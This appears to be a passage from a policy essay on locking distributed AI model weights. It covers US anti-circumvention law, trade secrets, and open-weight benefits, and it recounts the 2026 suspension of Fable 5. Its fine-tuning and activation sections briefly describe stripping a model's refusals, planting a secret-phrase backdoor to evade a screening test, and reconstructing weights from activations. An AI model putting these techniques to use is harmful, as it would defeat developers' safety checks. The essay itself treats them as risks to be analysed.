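People who write licenses for models already plan for this uncertainty. PyTorch, announcing the OpenMDW license, describes models as subject to overlapping rights that vary between countries. The license therefore grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. A developer that wants to restrict its model, however, needs at least one of those rights to exist. In the United States, relying on copyright in the weights alone would be unwise.

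### Bundled code and the limits set by courts

A developer could try to avoid the problem by encrypting the weights together with the program that runs them. People write that program, so copyright probably protects it, and anyone who decrypts the package also breaks a lock on the program. Courts have considered similar attempts to use copyrighted code to control something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes lawsuits in which manufacturers of durable goods used section 1201 for what critics considered anti-competitive purposes.

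Lexmark sold printers that rejected toner cartridges unless a chip on the cartridge completed a secret exchange with the printer. Static Control sold chips that imitated the exchange. In 2004, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary order against Static Control. The printer's program was unencrypted, so anyone who bought a printer could read it without completing the exchange. The court compared this to locking a house's back door while leaving the front door open. It also thought copyright probably didn't protect the tiny program on Lexmark's toner chip, because the program's function left little room for creative choices.

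About two months earlier, the Federal Circuit had decided a case that Chamberlain, a maker of garage door openers, brought against Skylink, which sold a universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that the remote bypassed a security feature controlling access to the opener's software. The court ruled for Skylink because customers were entitled to use the software they had bought. It held that a claim under section 1201 requires a reasonable connection between the unauthorized access and a right that copyright protects.

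In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, rejected the requirement that circumvention be connected to copyright infringement. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, and Blizzard, the game's maker, used software called Warden to detect and block such programs. The court found that Warden controlled access to the live game on Blizzard's servers, so MDY was liable for supplying a tool to get around it. Warden didn't control access to the code on a player's own disk, because the player could read that code at any time.

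In the Ninth Circuit, a claim against someone who breaks the lock on a bundle of weights and code has a reasonable chance. Under the reasoning in *Chamberlain*, the claim looks weaker, because the customer is allowed to run the code and only wants to copy the weights, which may not be protected by copyright. Bundling also fails if the same code is freely available elsewhere, since the lock then doesn't control access to it. Even a successful claim would cover only breaking the lock, and people who later copied the weights without the code would not infringe the code's copyright.

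*Lexmark* and *MDY* also suggest that some locks qualify more easily than others:

| Lock | Does it control access? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file with a license server | Probably, until the weights are in memory | Nobody can read the file without the key |
| Encrypted weights opened in a TEE | Probably | The hardware is supposed to keep even the owner from reading them |
| Signature check around readable weights | Probably not | The recipient can read the file without passing the check |
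| Network trained to need a password | Doubtful | The weights are readable, and the lock only withholds good answers |
| Weights that run well on only one type of chip | Doubtful | The weights are readable on any machine |

With an ordinary license server, a customer could argue that they didn't break anything, because the developer's own program decrypted the weights with the developer's permission and the customer only copied them from memory. The developer would reply that it had authorized the customer only to run the model, not to bypass the program and take the weights. A customer who attacks a TEE has a weaker argument because they have to defeat a barrier first. A TEE can therefore improve the developer's legal position even if it fails to protect the weights.

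Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) reports that copyright owners have begun suing AI companies under section 1201, partly because courts increasingly seem open to treating training as fair use (lawful use without permission). Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* describes defendants' argument that YouTube's protection only controls copying, so downloading its videos doesn't violate the ban on circumventing access controls. If courts accept this narrow reading, it could later help someone who extracts an AI developer's weights.

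### Exceptions for research and compatibility

Fair use doesn't excuse breaking a lock. Open Casebook's *Week 11* gives the example of a scholar who wants to analyze thousands of e-books by computer. The analysis may be perfectly lawful, but the scholar still can't decrypt the books to carry it out unless an exemption applies. The statute itself has several permanent exceptions:

- **Reverse engineering.** Someone with the right to use a program may break its lock to learn how to make an independently written program work with it. This might let a hospital connect a locked model to its records system, but not publish the weights, because compatibility has to be the only purpose.
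- **Encryption research.** A researcher may break encryption on a lawfully obtained copy if the research requires it and the researcher has tried in good faith to get permission. The exception covers only published works, so a model that the developer gives to a few partners in confidence may not qualify.
- **Security testing.** Researchers may look for flaws in a computer with its owner's or operator's permission. A bank can give that permission for its own server, so this exception could cover tests of attacks on sealed hardware, provided that the researchers don't infringe copyright or break other laws.
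- **Government work.** Authorized law enforcement and intelligence activities of the US government and the states are exempt, so section 1201 wouldn't stop an American spy agency from extracting weights.

The encryption exception allows a researcher to share circumvention tools only with collaborators or people checking the results. The security testing exception allows wider distribution, but only for testing.

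Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. These let people break certain locks but don't let anyone supply the tools. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024). Supporters wanted it to cover research on other harmful outputs too.

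The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her reasoning that researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. Companies can close a researcher's account whether or not the research violates the DMCA. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address the problem.

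The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* sees some good news in the refusal, which implies that common ways of testing AI systems may not violate section 1201. But the paper warns that breaking encryption for independent research probably remains illegal. Locked weights would therefore be harder to study lawfully than a hosted chatbot. An exemption for security research on computer programs might cover someone looking for flaws in the lock, but not obviously someone who unlocks a model to study its bias.

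The U.S. Copyright Office was more generous to researchers who analyze large collections of books and films. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register supported letting universities give outside researchers secure access to unlocked collections, but not letting them send copies, which might leak. A similar exemption for AI could let researchers test an unlocked model on a university's server without receiving the weights.

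The current exemptions took effect on October 28, 2024, and last three years under the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule (2024). For the next round, which has begun, the Office proposed renewing all but one of these exemptions and listed ten possible new classes in a notice dated October 28, 2026 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). The first comments are due on December 7, 2026.

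### Rules in other countries

Many laws against breaking technical locks go back to the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996. Countries that join must provide "adequate legal protection" against people who circumvent the technical measures authors use to protect their works. The treaty doesn't specify the penalties or require a separate ban on tools, so national laws differ.

| Law | Bans breaking the lock? | Bans supplying tools? | What the lock must protect |
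|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1201 | Yes, for access controls | Yes | A work protected by copyright |
| EU copyright directive (2001) | Yes, if the person knows or should know what they are doing | Yes | Copyright, a related right or the EU database right |
| EU software directive (2009) | No | Yes, if circumvention is the tool's only intended purpose | A computer program |
| Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act | No | Yes, including services | Content, programs or data that a business restricts; no copyright needed |

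The database right could matter for weights because it protects investment instead of creativity. Makers of a database can qualify if they spend substantial sums obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. But the contents have to be independent items that people can find individually, and one weight means little without the others. Sousa e Silva finds it difficult to say whether weights have the "systematic or methodical arrangement" that the law requires. The EU's highest court has accepted that a topographical map can be a database, though, which suggests a broad definition. Even if weights qualify, American developers might not be protected, since the right is generally reserved for people and companies based in the EU.

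The software directive would fit a bundled program better than the weights. It wouldn't make a customer liable for breaking the lock, but it could apply to someone who sold a tool whose only function was to break it.

Under Japan's unfair-competition law, a business can sue anyone who harms its interests by supplying a circumvention tool or service, whether or not anyone owns copyright in what the lock protects. The law exempts tools for testing and research, and customers who break a lock for their own use aren't liable under it, though Japanese copyright law has separate rules. A 2018 amendment extended the law to large collections of data that a company shares only with selected customers and controls electronically. Locked weights fit that description fairly well, although courts would have to confirm it. For a developer unsure whether it owns copyright in its weights, this approach seems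 better than section 1201.

### Trade secrets and contracts

In the United States, trade secret law is probably a stronger basis for a claim over weights than copyright. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places code under copyright but weights, datasets and prompts under trade secret law. The owner has to show that the information is valuable because it is secret, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encryption helps to show that the owner took such steps even if a skilled attacker can break it, because the steps don't have to be perfect.

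US trade secret law allows reverse engineering. Someone who buys a used scanner and extracts the model inside, without having promised anyone to keep it secret, may not have broken this law. The developer therefore needs a contract that forbids extraction and requires confidentiality. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls careful contract drafting the last real line of defense. Courts may be less willing to enforce such a ban if it is hidden in standard terms that thousands of customers never read. A signed agreement with a dozen partners is much safer, and it can also require audits and deletion and set the compensation for a leak in advance.

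A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and trade secret protection ends once the information becomes generally known. The person who leaked the weights remains liable, but the developer can't restore the secret by winning in court. Federal anti-hacking law is unlikely to help because it concerns access to a computer without permission, and customers have permission to use their own.

### A customer, a stranger and the publisher of a tool

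Suppose an American bank receives an encrypted model under a signed contract that forbids extraction. The bank unlocks the model with a tool that a programmer published, and posts the weights online. Someone who has never dealt with the model's developer then downloads them.

| Claim | Bank | Stranger | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the lock | Yes, if copyright protects the weights or bundled code | No, because the file is already unlocked | Only if they also broke it themselves |
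| Supplying the tool | No | No | Yes, if the lock protects a copyrighted work |
| Copying the weights | Yes, if copyright protects them | Yes, if copyright protects them | Possibly, for helping the bank, but hard to prove |
| Trade secret theft | Probably | Possibly, if they knew or should have known of the leak and the weights were still secret | Usually not, unless the tool contains secret information |
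| Breach of contract | Yes | No | No |

The bank is the easiest party to sue. Even if every copyright argument fails, it still broke its contract and probably misused a trade secret. It also has money to pay damages.

Without copyright in the weights, the developer has only a trade secret claim against a stranger who obtains the file, and that claim gets weaker as more people download it. Takedown notices, a separate legal tool for removing copies from websites, also depend on copyright.

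The programmer's liability also depends on copyright, but the developer doesn't have to prove that anyone used the tool to infringe. That advantage has become more valuable since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which Copyhype (2026) reports has unsettled the rules on liability for other people's infringements. Copyhype also quotes a law professor on what might follow if such liability becomes harder to prove. Section 1201 avoids some of this difficulty because it makes the supplier of a tool directly liable.

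If the programmer lives abroad, the developer can use section 1201 mainly against conduct in the United States, such as offering the tool to American customers. In 2001, the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov at a conference in Las Vegas over software that unlocked Adobe's e-books. Prosecutors later tried his employer, ElcomSoft. The court allowed the case because ElcomSoft had sold the program to Americans over the internet, but the jury acquitted the company in 2002.

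The developer can also use local law. In 2014, a court in Antigua convicted the owner of SlySoft, which sold software for copying Blu-ray discs. This was about seven years after SlySoft first defeated the studios' new keys. The company closed in 2016, but its developers soon continued under another name.

US trade secret law reaches further and can cover theft abroad by American citizens or companies, or by anyone if part of the scheme took place in the United States. It could work against a foreign competitor with American customers, offices or bank accounts, because a court can block its sales or seize its assets. It would do little against an anonymous group that posts the weights from a country whose courts won't cooperate, and almost nothing against that country's intelligence service.

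## Which benefits of open release survive a lock

A working lock restricts lawful users as well as thieves. How much lawful users lose depends on what they wanted from an open release. A hospital may only care that its scans stay in the building, while a researcher may need to read the weights.

### Eight benefits

"Openness" covers at least eight benefits, each defined here by what the user can do:

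- **Private local use.** Process a prompt without anyone else learning what it says or what the model answered.
- **Offline use.** Run the model on a machine that never connects to an outside network.
- **Low cost.** Pay for computing but not for permission, and choose the cheapest hardware or hosting company.
- **Fine-tuning.** Train the model on one's own data for any purpose, and keep the result.
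- **Inspection.** Read the weights and the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see what happens.
- **Reproducible research.** Run exactly the same model years later to check someone's findings.
- **Redistribution.** Give a working copy, modified or not, to anyone.
- **Independence.** Go on using the model whatever the developer does.

An open-weight release provides all eight benefits, although some licenses restrict commercial use, as Gillin (2026) notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. The table shows what a customer who follows the rules could do if each lock worked perfectly. It assumes that sealed hardware (a trusted execution environment, or TEE) comes with a lease and that device-bound weights don't.

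| Benefit | Hosted service | Leased weights | Device-bound weights | Sealed hardware | Homomorphic inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private local use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the approved software sends nothing out | Partly |
| Offline use | No | Until the lease ends | Yes | Until the lease ends | No |
| Low cost | Provider sets the price | Developer sets a fee | Fee, plus particular hardware | Fee, plus particular hardware | No |
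| Fine-tuning | If the provider offers it | If the developer's program allows it | If the lock survives it | With approved software only | Not in practice |
| Inspection | No | If the developer's program allows it | Depends on the design | Only what the approved software reveals | No |
| Reproducible research | Until the provider changes the model | Until permission lapses | While the device lasts | Until permission lapses | Until the developer stops decrypting |
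| Redistribution | No | No | No | No | No |
| Independence | No | No | Until the device breaks | No | No |

Offline use, reproducible research and independence conflict with revocation because users can't count on keeping a copy that the developer can stop. Better engineering won't change that. Device binding preserves these three benefits best, but only because the developer gives up the power to revoke. Private use, fine-tuning and inspection don't have this conflict, so better designs could preserve more of them.

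A lock raises costs even if the developer's fee is modest. When a developer publishes weights, any hosting company can offer the model, and these companies compete on price. A locked model has a single seller, even if it runs on the customer's own machine.

Homomorphic inference protects privacy only partly because the developer can normally read the answers it decrypts, and in one version the prompts too.

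Most locks preserve some of the user's independence, because the developer still can't quietly replace the model with a cheaper or more restricted version, as it could on its own servers. Cheng and colleagues call a distributed model an "immutable" artifact for this reason. The user of a locked copy therefore knows that the model won't change while it runs, but not how long it will keep running.

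### Fine-tuning inside a TEE

A bank that fine-tunes a sealed model gets a version adapted to its business, but has to keep it inside the TEE and loses it when the lease ends. The bank can use only training methods the developer has approved.

The developer could let the bank export only what the training added. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to each table of weights, stored as two thin tables that the software multiplies together. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, thin tables 16 numbers wide contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original 16.8 million. The correction is useless without the original model, so exporting it would mainly help the bank if it later renewed its license. The developer would also have to limit exports, because a customer who chose the training data cleverly might use many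 corrections to extract information about the original weights.

Privacy makes misuse harder to prevent. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and a TEE that keeps the bank's records private also hides the training data from the developer. The approved software could screen the data automatically, but Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem even for fine-tuning services that developers host themselves. The software could also test the fine-tuned model and block it if the model fails. A customer might evade this test by training the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

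### Showing researchers the activations

Activations are the numbers a network passes between layers as it processes a prompt. Researchers study them to find out, for example, whether a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. Outsiders can't study activations through an ordinary hosted service, which returns only text. Casper and colleagues note that the open release of DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the most capable ones.

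A developer could let researchers read activations inside a TEE without showing them the weights, but researchers with unlimited access could calculate the weights from the activations. Many layers multiply their input by a table of weights. About 4,096 sufficiently different pairs of input and output determine every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 table. The model produces one pair per token, so several pages of text could be enough, though rounding errors might require somewhat more.

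Supervised access therefore has to limit what leaves the TEE. The researcher could send in a program that analyzes the activations and returns only a chart or an accuracy score. If the TEE released at most 1 megabyte of results a day, copying 500 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take about 1,370 years. This arrangement would work well for a researcher who knows what to measure, but exploratory research often involves looking at a lot of raw data before finding a pattern.

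A university or a public institute would be a better supervisor than the developer, which might turn down a study that could embarrass it. The US Copyright Office favored a similar arrangement for locked books and films.

### Repeating a study after permission lapses

Suppose a team reports that a model gives unsafe medical advice in 8 percent of cases, and another team wants to check this three years later. If the weights are open, the second team can download the same file and confirm that it is unchanged, but if they are leased, it needs new permission from a developer that may have closed, lost interest or disliked the first result. The first team's saved answers would let others check its arithmetic, but not test the model on new questions.

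The models that developers withdraw may be the most worth studying. After OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, researchers who wanted to know what had gone wrong depended on OpenAI for access to it.

A developer could deposit the locked model and its key with an archive that grants short leases for research. Researchers could then keep using the model if the developer went bankrupt, though the archive would need strong security if the model was dangerous. Attestation is a more limited remedy. A signed report can show which weights and software produced a set of answers, which gives readers some evidence that the results are genuine even if nobody can repeat the experiment. Hosted services normally don't provide such reports.

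### What counts as open

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. All four locks fail this test. Many open-weight releases also fail it, because of restrictive licenses or missing information about the training data.

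In the slides for their proposal, Cheng and colleagues define open as "'open-access' instead of 'open-weight'", meaning that anyone can get the model and run it locally. They compare it to commercial software, which people can run without being able to read how it works. The comparison is fair for local execution, but "open-access" overstates the openness of a model that needs the owner's permission for every prompt. They also list users' loss of flexibility and inability to change the model among the general weaknesses of locks based on hardware or cryptography.

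Casper and colleagues say that hardware-locked and encrypted models are not open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They see such locks as possible steps toward a full release. A developer would first give a small group limited access, watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. A developer who offered a fine-tuning service during this period would typically leave the training data unrestricted, since the purpose is to see what people will do once they have the weights.

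Staged access is easier to enforce than permanent control because the lock has to hold for only a few months. Users also get the missing benefits eventually, unless the developer decides not to publish. However, Casper and colleagues doubt that current locks are practical even for this. They think hardware locking could help safety only in niche applications. They also discuss splitting a model between the user's machine and the developer's server, but if the server holds only a small part, attackers can easily reconstruct it. Exchanging data between the two computers for every token also slows the model down.

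*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. It credits open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research and broader access, but warns that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for the risks. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls bans on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

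### Why companies choose open weights

Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of traffic through Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes requests to many different models, rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a similar service, were also open-weight. Companies told Gillin that they wanted lower costs and a choice of models for different jobs, and one founder said that using a leading model for every task was excessive.

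These figures cover only the customers of two services, most of whom seem to run the models on other companies' servers. They benefit more from low prices and competition between hosts than from privacy or offline use. A lock that let one company control the price would therefore take away much of what attracted them, even if it allowed local use.

Other companies care more about their data. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) describes the anger when Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days. Anthropic said it needed the records to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. Some customers now want open models on equipment they control, although this takes more expertise and may mean using a less capable model. A security executive called this "trading control for responsibility". A sealed copy of a leading model could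 suit these customers well, because they want to keep their prompts private and may not care whether they can read the weights.

Governments, universities and startups may need more than privacy. Just Security argues that most of them can't build leading models and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones, so they will adapt open models to local languages and laws. A locked model might let them do this, but they would still depend on its provider.

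### Anthropic's and Nvidia's statements

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urges the government not to prohibit open weights. Its signatories include Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. The letter argues that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that cyber defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

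Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a published statement that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they expand access and give customers more control. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

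Both companies have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and in September it bought Hugging Face, the main site for sharing those models, for nearly $13 billion.

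A lock would partly answer each side's concern, though neither statement is about locks. It would address Amodei's objection that developers can't withdraw released weights, as long as nobody broke the lock. It could also give customers the control over their data that the letter asks for, but it couldn't free them from relying on a single provider.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to them, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used the models through other companies also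 lost access. LBC reports that Amazon's cloud company said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic found in later tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. That would make the order look like a mistake, but most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which the order harmed.

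The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a stricter filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests went to an older model. A researcher who tested Fable 5 in its first three days and repeated the tests in July might therefore have got different results, even though the service had the same name.

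The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. In August, the government reportedly finalized a framework for reviewing leading models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also described a de facto licensing system.

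The case shows what can happen when a developer can cut off access, but not how a lock on distributed weights would perform, because the models were hosted. Khawam (2026) contrasts the case with published weights in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, which argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the order would have had no effect on copies people had already saved.

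The effect on locked copies would have depended on the lock. Homomorphic inference would have stopped as soon as Anthropic refused to decrypt answers, and 24-hour leases would have expired by the next evening. A customer with a 30-day lease wouldn't have had to renew until July 9 at the earliest, after the order had ended. But for an older model with renewals spread evenly over the month, about 63 percent of customers would have lost access at some point during the 19 days. Copies bound to a device, without a lease, would have kept running.

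Long leases therefore protect customers from a hasty order, but they also delay the effect of a justified one. A government that knows shorter leases are possible might insist on them. Unlike the release of dangerous weights, a mistaken revocation can be reversed, as this one was. But 19 days without a model could seriously harm a hospital that relied on it.

### Mistakes and pressure by the developer

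A developer can also cut off the wrong customer without a government order. Suppose 2 of its 1,000 customers are misusing a model, and its monitoring flags 90 percent of misusers and 1 percent of honest customers. On average, it will flag 1.8 misusers and about 10 honest customers, so if the developer revokes access automatically, about 85 percent of revocations will be mistakes. A person should therefore review each case first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

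The power to refuse renewal also helps the developer in negotiations. If testing and installing a replacement would cost a hospital $600,000, and the hospital expects to use the replacement for three years, the developer can raise the annual fee by almost $200,000 before switching becomes worthwhile. The developer could also demand access to the hospital's data, or refuse to renew the license of a researcher who had published criticism. With open weights, the hospital can keep using its copy.

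Cheng and colleagues reply that owner control needn't allow arbitrary denial of service. They suggest that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and follow published rules, could make permission decisions transparent and auditable, which would make secret discrimination harder. But someone still has to write the rules, and a program that grants permission automatically may leave the developer unable to act in an emergency. If the developer can override the program, so can a government that controls the developer.

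They also suggest dividing the power to grant permission among several parties. Suppose five organizations hold parts of a key and any three can approve a renewal. Two mistaken or coerced organizations could then neither approve a renewal nor block one. This protects customers much better than a promise from the developer, provided the organizations are in different countries. If all five were American, one US order could reach them all. An urgent revocation would also take longer, because at least three organizations would have to agree to stop approving renewals.

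A contract can require notice, reasons and an appeal before a revocation, and can fix the price of renewals. These terms can help in ordinary disputes, but they won't help much against a government order that takes effect immediately.

### Compared with what?

Whether a locked model benefits users depends on what the developer would have done without the lock. A company that has never published its leading models, such as Anthropic, would probably have offered only a hosted service. For its customers, a locked copy adds privacy and perhaps some offline use. If a company that used to publish its models starts locking them, its users lose at least the ability to redistribute them, and probably much more.

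A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *o*, *l* and *h* be the value to a user of an open, a locked and a hosted model, and let *q* be the share of locked models that developers would otherwise have published. If they would have hosted the rest, locks benefit this user on average when

*q* < (*l* − *h*) / (*o* − *h*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open model is worth 1 and a hosted one 0.2. A hospital that mainly wants privacy might value a locked model at 0.9, and would benefit from locks if fewer than 87.5 percent of locked models would otherwise have been open and the rest hosted. A researcher who studies activations might value a locked model at only 0.3, and would lose if that share were above 12.5 percent. The hospital and the researcher could therefore reasonably disagree about the same lock.

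Nobody knows what *q* would be. Developers that publish weights today might welcome a way to charge for them. But as long as rivals publish good models without locks, a developer that locks its own risks losing the customers who chose its models for low prices and a choice of hosts.
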